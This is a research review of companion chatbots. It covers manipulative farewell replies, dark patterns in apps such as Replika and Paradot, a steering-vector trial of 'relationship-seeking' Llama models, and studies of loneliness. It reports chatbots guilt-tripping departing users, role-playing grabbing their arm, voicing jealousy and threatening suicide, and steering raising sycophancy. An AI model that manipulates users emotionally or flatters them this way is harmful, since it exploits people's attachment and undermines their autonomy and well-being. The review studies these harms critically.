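To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion built on GPT-4, and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with one of six randomly chosen replies, and participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a similar exchange from a fictional company's app and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using it.

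| Tactic | Jessie's reply | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Goodbye and take care." | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
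| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

(Some replies are shortened, and the neutral reply in the later experiment was "Okay. That's all for now.")

All five tactics kept people in the chat longer than the neutral reply did. The paper's main figure, an increase of up to 14 times, is a rise from almost no further messages to three or four. The participants also had not decided to leave. They were instructed to say goodbye when their time was up and told that they could keep chatting afterwards. In addition, "I want to say one more thing" practically requires an answer, unlike the neutral "Goodbye and take care".

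The transcripts are better evidence that the tactics delay people who want to leave. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which participants wrote back after the chatbot used one of the tactics, 50 for each tactic. In 75% of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43%, they did so politely or otherwise softened their exit. Even after the chatbot role-played grabbing their arm, one participant offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST".

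Participants also rated how curious, guilty, angry and entertained they felt on reading Jessie's reply. Curiosity accounted for the effect of "one more thing" on time, messages and words. Anger accounted for extra messages and words under every tactic, but not for extra time, which is consistent with people writing a quick objection. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the increase. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, "one more thing" raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment unchanged. The tactic worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

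This counts against the assumption behind Chai's measure, since people stayed longer without enjoying themselves more. The finding on guilt is much less secure because, as the researchers point out, few people feel they owe anything to a chatbot they met 15 minutes ago. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI, nearly all aged 18 to 25. One had decided to delete Replika after her exams, and the companion's farewell made her "second-guess everything".

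Some tactics would probably drive customers away. Restraint (the grab on the arm) and emotional neglect made people more likely to say they would quit and warn others. The belief that the company deserved to be sued rose from 17 points to 37 with restraint and 31 with neglect. The curiosity hook ("One more thing") raised none of these. In Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas attributes this to people not being very good at detecting the tactic. Participants in his own data did rate it as more manipulative than the neutral reply, though, so they seem to have noticed it and not minded much. A company that compared versions by usage and complaints would therefore tend to keep the curiosity hook and drop restraint.

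### Whether the audit shows intention

De Freitas and colleagues say their audit confirms that some platforms "actively exploit" farewells. But the audit recorded the chatbots' replies, not the companies' design decisions. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, so some of the attempts to keep people from leaving may come from the users who wrote those characters.

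Chai's result makes it harder to infer a company's intentions from these percentages. Of the five companies, only Chai has published research, described above, with the explicit goal of keeping users in conversation, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells. Chai may have changed its models or methods in the two years between that paper and the audit. Still, a company can apparently aim for engagement without its chatbots producing many manipulative farewells.

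When Wired asked two of the companies about the study in 2025, Replika said its companion lets users log off easily and even encourages breaks, and Character.AI said it had not reviewed the paper. Replika's answer is hard to reconcile with a rate of 31%, unless the company was describing what it intended rather than what the product did.

### Features that someone had to build

Features such as a shop or a relationship meter are better evidence of a company's intentions than anything a chatbot writes, because developers have to add them deliberately, while a language model can pick up a pleading tone in training. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five popular apps in November 2025: Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky. A researcher followed the same script in each, first as a new user and then as a paying one, and colleagues annotated the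 recordings. Of 171 instances in which an app presented a character as human-like, 67 were in the interface, 84 were in the model's output, and 20 could not be assigned to either by the annotators.

Replika's interface includes a "diary" that describes what the character did and thought while the user was away. Some entries seem to steer the user towards particular topics or more personal disclosures. The developer chose to make the character appear to have a life between conversations, but a model can also invent such a life on its own. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, lonely on a trip, sent her companion chatbot a photo of the place. The chatbot recommended a nearby restaurant and said it had eaten there on a business trip with colleagues. She knew this was made up but still felt less lonely.

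Linky, Paradot and Replika also assign a level to the user's relationship with the character. The designers decide which actions raise the level and what each level unlocks, which can include greater "intimacy". Users see a higher level as progress in a romance or friendship. Paradot users also earn "relationship points". It is hard to think of a purpose for this system other than encouraging the actions it rewards, so the influence on behaviour is intended. It is less clear whether the designers also wanted users to feel more attached or only to open the app more often.

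The developer decides when a companion app may send unprompted messages and how easily users can stop them, while the model or a template supplies the words. Rauh and colleagues left each app unused for 4 hours and then for 25 to see what it sent. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and users had to change at least four settings on two screens to turn them off. Linky and Paradot also gave users in-app currency for turning notifications on. The messages can be more personal than ordinary marketing. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants visited her boyfriend, her Character.AI companion sent her a notification asking why she was "with a person and not me right now".

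Companies charge for closeness in several ways, and they decide both the price and when users see it. All five apps that Rauh and colleagues examined have their own currency, which makes it harder for users to see how much real money they are spending. Paradot showed a new user a message that memories were forming and, when she clicked to see them, an offer to upgrade. Replika shows the companion's avatar behind the subscription screen, and the companion responds warmly when the user buys it something.

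One of Chen and Hiniker's participants described a less obvious way that a companion can lead users to pay. Her companion on an app called BIMOBIMO would block her during arguments, and winning him back used up her free daily messages, after which she had to pay. The message limit is certainly deliberate, but the quarrels may not be, since a model trained on enough romantic fiction will start quarrels without being designed to. If the company's logs showed that arguments became more frequent as users approached the limit, the timing would probably not be a coincidence.

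These studies show what the apps contain, but not how much each feature changes users' behaviour. Rauh and colleagues saw only the first days of use, through a single profile of a man looking for women. Chen and Hiniker heard only from people willing to discuss an AI romance, and saw only the excerpts those people chose to share. They repeatedly say that companions are "designed to" hold on to users, but they infer this from how the companions behaved, which may not reflect the company's design. In their most alarming case, a companion threatened suicide when a participant tried to end the relationship, but another user had created that character, basing it on a figure in a novel who had a mental illness.

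### Classifications of manipulative design

Researchers call features like these *dark patterns*, a term that originally described website designs that trick people into doing things they would not otherwise do. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, drew on hundreds of earlier classifications and arrived at 37 patterns that could apply to chatbots. They sort them into five groups:

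- exploiting users' data and the chatbot's memory
- misleading users about what the chatbot is or can do
- prolonging use at the expense of users' autonomy
- creating a false social or emotional connection
- pressing users to spend money

Joshi and colleagues count a design pattern as dark whether or not anyone intended it, and Rauh and colleagues use a similar definition. Such a definition helps regulators and designers find features that work against users, but it also means that the label "dark pattern" is not evidence of a motive. Joshi and colleagues do argue that differences between platforms point to design choices, which is reasonable if "choice" includes choices made for reasons other than producing the pattern.

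In *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, Hiniker, Chen and colleagues list seven designs that exploit people's urge to build and look after relationships: baiting users into arguments, isolating them from other people, manufacturing intimacy, endlessly coaxing them to continue, soliciting care, validating them excessively, and making them doubt their own thoughts. For each design, they name the human tendency involved, the possible harm, and how a company could profit from it.

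Under the definition, the pattern must exploit users "so that" they serve the product's interests, but the examples do not always show this purpose. Several of the ways to make money are hypothetical. In one example of manufactured intimacy, Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose assistant, ended an essay by thanking its human partner. The user took this acknowledgement, which had no apparent commercial purpose, as a declaration of love, and a relationship followed.

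Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, call simulated intimacy "a deliberate design strategy". They base this partly on an audit in which one researcher had ten exchanges with each of six chatbots. One of their examples is text that appears gradually, as if someone were typing, which they describe as technically unnecessary. But language models produce text piece by piece, and showing it as it arrives spares users a wait. Gradual text may well make a chatbot seem thoughtful, though this may be a side effect.

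Some of these patterns are common outside companion apps. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites results from DarkBench, a benchmark designed to provoke manipulative replies, in which dark patterns appeared in roughly half of conversations across 14 models. It also cites evidence that people who recognise a manipulative design still report that it influences them. If so, warning users will protect them only partly.

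### What direct evidence looks like

In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules for its chatbots listed romantic or sensual conversations with children as acceptable. Legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said the passages were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. The rules are strong evidence that Meta knew such conversations could happen, because someone had to think of them in order to permit them. An audit could not have shown this. The rules are weaker evidence that Meta wanted children to become attached to its chatbots, because they cover only what a chatbot may do. On the rules alone, any such attachment would be a foreseen side effect.

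A system prompt is more direct evidence of a company's aim. The instructions for Ani, an animated companion that xAI released in July 2025, became public soon after its launch. They cast Ani as the user's girlfriend, extremely jealous and in a codependent relationship with him, so the jealousy can't be attributed to training data or raters' preferences. The instructions alone do not establish whether xAI wanted users to feel guilty about spending time elsewhere. Chai's paper, by contrast, states that the company wanted longer use and more returning users. But Chai used a reward model to select replies, and the paper does not examine which feelings those replies relied on.

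## What four weeks with a relationship-seeking chatbot does to attachment and mood

Audits can show how a companion chatbot behaves, but not whether its behaviour makes people attached to it. People who already use one may have been lonelier, or fonder of machines, before they started. To separate the chatbot's effect from what users were already like, researchers have to randomly assign people to versions that behave differently and follow them over time. Kirk and colleagues did this between April and June 2025. The team works mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Their figures on how many British adults use AI for company come from the sign-up survey for the same experiment.

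The researchers varied what they call relationship-seeking behaviour. A relationship-seeking chatbot displays humour, personality and emotion, claims to have its own experiences, reveals more about itself over time and expresses personal interest in the user.

### Turning relationship-seeking up and down

The researchers changed the model's behaviour using a *steering vector*. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is a list of the same length that specifies a direction in the space of possible activations. If h is the model's activations at a chosen layer and v is the vector, the steered model continues its computation with h + λv in place of h. The multiplier λ sets the strength. The software adds the vector at λ = +1, subtracts it at λ = −1, and leaves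 the released model unchanged at λ = 0.

Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, a model Meta released openly in 2024. To find v, they took about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking reply and one reserved reply to the same message. They left the model unchanged and adjusted only v until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and the reserved ones less likely, and subtracting it did the reverse.

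A system prompt would have been simpler than steering, but users can get a model to depart from its instructions. When simulated users asked a chatbot midway through a conversation to act more like a close friend or more like a tool, prompted models moved by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model moved by less than 0.25. A preliminary study with 297 people also confirmed that participants noticed more relationship-seeking as λ rose and that the replies remained coherent.

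The vector increased sycophancy as well as friendliness. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = +1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trials used. This matches what Ibrahim and colleagues found when they trained models to be warm. Because the vector changed both traits, the trials cannot separate the effect of a chatbot's friendliness from that of its sycophancy.

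### The two trials

In the main trial, 1,996 of the 2,028 people who signed up talked to the model at least once, and 1,820 stayed to the end. They talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person was randomly assigned one of five strengths of relationship-seeking (λ = −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1), one of two conversation topics, and a model with or without memory.

Half the participants discussed their emotional lives, choosing from 25 topics in areas such as health, work and relationships. The other half debated British policy with a model that argued for each proposal. In the memory condition, the system prompt included GPT-4o's summary of the earlier conversations, while without memory each conversation started afresh.

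A second trial gave 1,506 other people from the same pool a single session and a follow-up survey about a month later. People were randomly assigned to conditions within each trial but not to the trials themselves, so comparisons between daily and single use are weaker evidence than comparisons within either trial.

The main results compare the average for the two positive strengths (the "warm" versions) with the average for the two negative strengths (the "reserved" versions). The table shows these differences in the main trial, along with the differences between emotional and political conversations. All scales run from 0 to 100.

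| Outcome | Warm minus reserved | Emotional minus political |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | +0.2 | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
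| Impression that AI is conscious | +11.0 | +5.4 |

(The differences of +0.6 and +0.2 are too small to distinguish from zero.)

The comparison leaves out the unsteered model, so a difference could come from warmth raising a score, reserve lowering it, or both. Making an ordinary chatbot somewhat warmer would probably produce smaller changes than the table suggests.

### The early advantage shrinks

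After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the reserved ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the 19 intervals, while ratings of the reserved versions rose by 0.19 per session, or about 3.6 points. The gap therefore narrowed at least as much because people came to enjoy the reserved chatbots as because they tired of the warm ones.

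On average, participants rated the warm versions no more helpful than the reserved ones, and this did not change over the month. They apparently grew used to the warmth without changing their minds about how useful the chatbot was.

Emotional conversations lost their appeal in a similar way. At first they were 2.6 points more engaging than political ones, but they were no more engaging over the month as a whole, and people found them less helpful.

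### Sadness at the end of the week

The researchers measured attachment mainly by asking participants to rate one statement every Friday: "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The rating, which they call separation distress, was 6 points higher with the warm versions.

Separation distress also rose over time in every condition, by an average of 1.9 points a week, and slightly faster when λ was higher. But the rise came mainly in the fourth week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model permanently rather than just for the weekend. The same statement therefore described a bigger loss that Friday, and a higher score need not mean that attachment had been building steadily. The 6-point difference between the warm and reserved versions is more reliable, because both groups lost daily access at the same point.

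People's ratings of how connected they felt to the AI and how well it understood them fell by an average of 1.7 points a week, and fell faster when λ was higher. Kirk and colleagues contrast this with a healthy human relationship, in which the first excitement fades but the bond deepens. Still, the warm versions scored much higher on feeling understood over the month as a whole.

The subject of conversation affected reliance much more than the chatbot's personality did. People who discussed their emotional lives were more likely to want the AI's help with problems between sessions, or to act on its advice, and the difference from the political group grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. A reserved chatbot may therefore still encourage reliance if people bring their personal troubles to it. (Some of the difference may be a matter of opportunity, since a debate about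 policy offers little advice to act on.)

Memory had little effect. Participants noticed it, rating the chatbot's recall at 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without, but it made no difference to how engaging or likeable they found the chatbot, and it mostly did not affect attachment. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm version rated it 13 points more personalised, so warmth can apparently make users feel known. Memory might matter more in a companion that can draw on months of confidences rather than a few weeks of short chats.

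### Choosing to say goodbye

Ratings of sadness depend on people reporting their feelings accurately, so Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or leave at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. In the main trial, 44% chose to say goodbye, and they had reported more separation distress than the others (66 points against 36).

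The choice to say goodbye was less closely tied to warmth. People said goodbye most often to the moderately warm version, but many also said goodbye to the coldest, so there was no detectable average difference between warm and reserved versions. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse about the AI afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% for the other versions.

Some people say goodbye only out of politeness, and the single-session trial gives an idea of how many. The odds of saying goodbye were 2.02 times as high after a month as after one session, which Kirk and colleagues describe as people being twice as likely to do so. If 44% said goodbye after a month, those odds imply that about 28% did after one session, so the month-long group was roughly 1.6 times as likely to say goodbye. The gap is still large, but politeness could account for more than half of the goodbyes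 after a month, and participants in the two trials may have differed in other ways.

### Liking and wanting

Research on addiction distinguishes *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, from *wanting*, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but someone can keep pursuing an activity that gives less and less pleasure, as gamblers and smokers sometimes do. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the chatbot. When they tracked individuals over time, they measured wanting by separation distress.

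People who had used a warm version were 5.8 points more inclined to seek companionship from AI again, after adjustment for their answers at the start. A single session had no detectable effect on this inclination a month later. The warm versions were losing their appeal over the same period, so this is the trial's best evidence that how much people liked the chatbot diverged from how much they wanted AI companionship.

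In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the institute's research, Gausen described the result as people seeking more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less. That goes further than the trial, which recorded whether people intended to seek companionship, not whether they did. Participants were paid to return every weekday, so their attendance is little evidence of how much they wanted to. Gausen also spoke of self-reinforcing loops of attachment. The evidence for a loop is that people who felt more separation distress also intended more strongly to seek companionship. However, some people may have been more drawn to AI than others, which would raise both scores without either causing the other.

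### Four profiles and the number needed to harm

To see how often liking and wanting came apart in individuals, the researchers estimated whether each person's scores rose or fell over the month. This gave four profiles:

| Profile | Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned engagement | Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Decoupled dependency | Fell | Rose | 23.0% |
| Aligned disengagement | Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
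| Decoupled satiation | Rose | Fell | 13.8% |

The largest group came to like the chatbot more and to feel sadder about stopping, as one would expect with any enjoyable pastime. The profile that caused concern is decoupled dependency, in which people liked the chatbot less but felt sadder about stopping.

Kirk and colleagues express the effect on this profile as a *number needed to harm*, an epidemiological measure of how many people must be exposed for one more to be affected. It is 1 divided by the difference in risk between exposed and unexposed people. The number was 23, or about 4.3 extra cases per 100 people, both for warm versions compared with reserved ones and for emotional conversations compared with political ones. It was 11, or about 9.1 extra cases per 100, for people who had both a warm version and emotional conversations, compared with people who had neither. The published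 odds ratio for this last comparison implies that the profile's share rose from roughly 18% to 27%.

These tests were one-sided, so they tested only for a rise in the share. Two-sided tests, which also allow for a fall, would roughly double the p-values (the probabilities of seeing differences this large by chance). The p-value for warm versions would rise from 0.025 to about 0.05, which is borderline. The combined result would remain strong, with its p-value rising from 0.002 to about 0.004.

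The outcome being counted is a bigger problem than the statistics. The profiles depend on the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly fits the dependency profile, even if they don't struggle without the chatbot. The rise in sadness came mostly in the final week. The measure is conventionally called "harm," but the 9 extra people in 100 showed only a pattern that might precede dependence.

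The use of the word "attachment" is disputed. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots, which concluded that people form meaningful bonds with them but that the evidence falls short of showing true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Kirk and colleagues found sadness, reliance and a wish for more contact, but these findings are not enough to establish whether such feelings work as a bond with a person does.

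### Why a moderate dose had the largest effects

Of the five strengths of relationship-seeking tested, λ = 0.5 had the highest scores for engagement, attachment, seeing the AI as a friend and wanting companionship in future. Scores were lower at the stronger setting of λ = 1.

The fitted curves have a positive term in λ and negative terms in λ² and λ³. At λ = 0.5, the squared term is only a quarter of its size at λ = 1 and the cubed term an eighth, so the benefit of extra warmth still dominates. By λ = 1, the negative terms have grown enough to bring the curve back down. The trial tested no values between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1, so the true peak could be some way to either side of 0.5.

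The equation describes the peak but does not explain it. Kirk and colleagues compare it to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. People may not accept a machine that gushes or talks about a life it cannot have had. Incoherent replies are an unlikely cause, because the preliminary study found little loss of coherence at these strengths. But the trials did not test the uncanny-valley explanation, and half of the participants were debating policy, where effusiveness may just seem out of place. People who choose a romantic companion might prefer a higher dose.

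To see where commercial models fall on this scale, the researchers gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median 2025 model matched the steered Llama at λ = 0.28 (margin of error: 0.22 to 0.39).

This figure is about midway between 0 and 0.5, though the trend was upwards. Kirk and colleagues describe it as close to 0.5, the dose with the largest effects. A value of 0 is not neutral, because it represents Llama-3.1's ordinary manner. The figure covers models as their developers supply them and doesn't include those of 2026. A companion app that adds a girlfriend persona in its system prompt could score well above it.

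### Mood improved briefly, health did not

People felt 2.5 points better on average after talking to a warm version than after a reserved one. This advantage faded over the month, as did the warm versions' appeal.

Participants who used warm chatbots for four weeks did not end up in clearly better emotional or social health than those who used reserved ones. Before and after this period, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact, which the researchers combined into one score for emotional health and one for social health. The estimated difference in emotional health between the two groups was about zero, with a range from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ from one another). For social health, the difference was 0.04 in favour of the warm versions, with a range from −0.02 to 0.10. These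 ranges rule out all but a very small average benefit or harm from warmth over a month.

They do not show that talking to a chatbot is useless, because both groups talked to one. Nobody was randomly assigned to go without. The single-session trial is the nearest substitute, and people who had a month of emotional conversations ended up no better or worse than people who had talked to the AI once. People who had debated policy for a month did better than the single-session group, by 0.09 standard deviations. (The published margin of error, 0.08 to 0.25, is not centred on that estimate, so one of the figures is probably a misprint.)

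The main trial randomly assigned participants to discuss either their emotions or policy. Those who discussed their emotions had slightly worse emotional health at the end, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations did no direct harm but took the place of something better. That interpretation depends on comparing the two trials, and the daily group's routine and regular payment might have improved their mood whatever they discussed.

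Human company may be a better use of the time than a chatbot. beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* presents a 2026 experiment in which a human peer relieved loneliness more than a supportive chatbot did.

### A friend, and perhaps a conscious one

The largest effect in the table is on how people saw the chatbot. Warm versions moved people's ratings 14.5 points towards "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, although on average they still rated it nearer to "tool". The shift appeared by the end of the first week and then held steady.

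Warmth also affected beliefs about AI in general. Participants answered questions about whether AI assistants *seem* conscious in conversation and whether they *are* conscious, including whether they have emotions, self-awareness, pleasure and pain. The warm group scored 11 points higher than the reserved group on seeming conscious and 4.9 points higher on being conscious, though most participants still thought that AI is not conscious. After a single session, the difference on being conscious was 0.9 points, indistinguishable from zero. Repeated contact with one chatbot therefore seems to have changed opinions about AI in general.

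The researchers asked these questions only at the end, so the trial cannot show how many people changed their minds or in which direction. Some of the difference may exist because reserved chatbots made people more sceptical. Either way, a company that adjusts its chatbot's tone to please customers also affects what they believe about machine minds, perhaps without considering this.

### How far the results reach

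The participants were ordinary adults paid £12 an hour for short, scheduled conversations with a model they had not chosen, and 93% said they had enjoyed the study. Their experience was very different from that of someone who talks to a chosen companion late into the night. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) found that existing Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about. Longer and freer use, or a more capable model than Llama-3.1, could produce stronger effects. A general sample also includes few people in crisis, and an average effect near zero could hide harm to some of them and benefit to others.

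Kirk and colleagues released the study as a preprint on 1 December 2025 and have since revised it. A year later, it seems to have no journal version, formal reply or direct replication. The nearest comparison is a four-week randomised trial with 981 people, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It varied whether people typed or spoke to the chatbot, how engaging its voice was and what kind of conversation they had. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises the results: these choices influenced emotional dependence, and people who trusted the chatbot more at the outset, or found it more socially attractive, became more dependent. The trial supports the general finding that design and conversation topic both matter, but it does not test the peak at a moderate dose.

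### What this means for training on first impressions

The warm version's advantage in engagement over the reserved version was well over twice as large after one conversation as after twenty. Training on first impressions, much as preference tuning does, therefore rewards warmth more than users' later responses would justify, and produces the attachment and the beliefs about consciousness as side effects.

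Waiting longer before asking for a rating would reduce this error but not remove the incentive, because users still rated the warm versions higher on the last day. The effect of waiting also depends on what the developer measures. Warmth would have a smaller advantage in later ratings of enjoyment. If people act on the intentions they reported here, it might have a larger advantage in later measures of demand, such as the share of users who return after 30 days, which Chai measured in its experiments. Warmth would have had almost no advantage in ratings of helpfulness at any stage.

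## Loneliness and well-being among adults who use chatbots for longer

Adults who use chatbots for company often report lower well-being than other users. The chatbots may have caused this, or unhappy and lonely people may be more likely to seek a chatbot's company. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations because every participant talked to a chatbot. The best evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign some people to use a chatbot and others not to. Studies that follow the same people over time provide weaker evidence, and one-time surveys provide weaker evidence still.

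### Paying people to give up AI assistants

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 US adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. They randomly assigned 306 to abstain for 14 days and 319 to abstain for one day. They gave the comparison group one day off, rather than none, to keep the two groups' expectations and dropout rates similar.

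A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI assistants. It also checked each participant's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, which covers all their devices and so would have included ChatGPT use on a phone. The researchers relied on what participants told them about using other assistants on a phone. Among those who finished the study, 81% of the 14-day group and 92% of the one-day group complied fully.

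Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, a small effect that would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile. The 14-day group also reported more support from other people and more frequent contact in person. In daily surveys they reported interacting with more people, and this difference grew over the two weeks. According to the paper's abstract, they also spent more time socialising. The average difference in time was not statistically significant, but it also grew. Mood, general well-being and working hours did not change detectably.

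Some participants explained the change in comments. In about 8% of these, they said they asked people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. In another 42%, they reported little or no change in their social lives.

Among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey two weeks after the experiment, the 14-day group was still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16 standard deviations. The 14-day group also reported using AI less, but usage records shared by some participants showed no significant difference. The lasting effect may therefore come more from renewed contact with people than from continuing to avoid AI.

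The participants knew which group they were in, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the 14-day group. The 14-day group could also earn a bonus of $80, while the others could earn less than $6. The 14-day group's mood did not improve, which suggests that the money had not simply cheered them up. But people told to give up AI for two weeks may have guessed that the researchers expected them to socialise more.

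The experiment studied general-purpose assistants, not companions. Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84% of participants, and a fifth had never used AI socially. Only 3% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. The results suggest that even a tool used for recipes and work can reduce everyday contact with people. They don't show how a lonely person would respond to losing a companion chatbot. That person might call a friend or just miss the chatbot, and would also be unlikely to give it up for $40 a week.

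### Experiments that give people a chatbot

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of giving people a companion chatbot to talk to. According to De Freitas's later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a conversation with the companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. It helped mainly because people felt heard. Over a week of daily use, the companion continued to relieve loneliness, but the relief did not accumulate from one session to the next.

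Results were less favourable to chatbots in the 2026 experiment, where a human peer relieved university students' loneliness more than a chatbot did. Some students wrote in a journal instead, and the psychologist Elizabeth Dunn, whose team ran the experiment, reports in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that the chatbot did no better than the journal. Findings on journals may differ because relief straight after a conversation can fade before a later survey. The human partners also had an advantage because, according to De Freitas's review, they had briefly met the participants face to face.

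PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a comparison in which Replika users were less lonely than a control group after one, three and five months. The control group had access to counselling and health education, and the two groups had similar loneliness scores at the start. However, the groups may have differed in other ways unless participants were randomly assigned.

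*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found no significant effect of 21 days with a companion chatbot on people's social health and relationships. Participants who saw the chatbot as more human-like reported larger effects on their interactions with family and friends. But the researchers did not assign people to see it that way, so those participants may have differed from the rest to begin with.

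The same problem affects the findings on heavy use from OpenAI and MIT's four-week trial of 981 people, mentioned earlier. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the effect of talking to ChatGPT by voice depended on people's emotional state at the start and their total time using it. The trial randomly assigned people to type or speak, but they chose how many minutes to spend. If the heaviest users ended up worse off, the extra minutes may have hurt them, or people who were already struggling may have used it for longer.

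Phang and colleagues also used software to search more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for signs of emotion, and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of people produced a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. An average effect near zero could hide a large effect on these people.

### Following the same people for a year

Researchers studying longer periods have mostly observed what people choose to do. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, gives the sample as 2,149 people, of whom 979 completed all four surveys. In each survey, 26–30% had recently used chatbots socially, such as for conversation or advice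 on life decisions.

With four surveys, Folk and Dunn could check which change came first. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months after that. When Folk and Dunn looked at social connection instead, feeling less connected again predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is therefore stronger than the evidence for the reverse. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory and they measured isolation with a single question.

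Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 US adults who used Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used chatbots most intensively at the start later used them more for companionship and confided in them more. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217.

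The researchers propose that early use leads to continued use, which reduces time with other people and so lowers well-being. At the second survey, people one standard deviation higher in intensity of use spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. Each additional standard deviation of time with others was associated with about 0.14 higher well-being. Multiplying the two figures gives about 0.02, the part of the link between use and lower well-being that reduced time with others would account for.

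On the paper's estimates, reduced contact explains less than a third of the link between intensive use and lower well-being, which does not support the abstract's claim that it "mainly explained" the lower well-being. After the researchers allowed for contact, intensive use was still associated with well-being that was 0.06 lower. This remaining difference was not statistically significant, but that doesn't mean it is zero.

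The order of events is also uncertain. The second survey measured continued use, time with people and well-being together, so some people may have become unhappy first, then withdrawn from friends and turned to a chatbot. How intensively people used Character.AI at the start had no detectable direct link with their well-being a year later. The researchers also repeated the analysis with simulated figures for use at points between the two surveys. The link between use and well-being stayed negative but weakened as they gave more weight to the earlier survey. This would be expected if unhappiness drove use, but also if use affected well-being and the effect faded within months.

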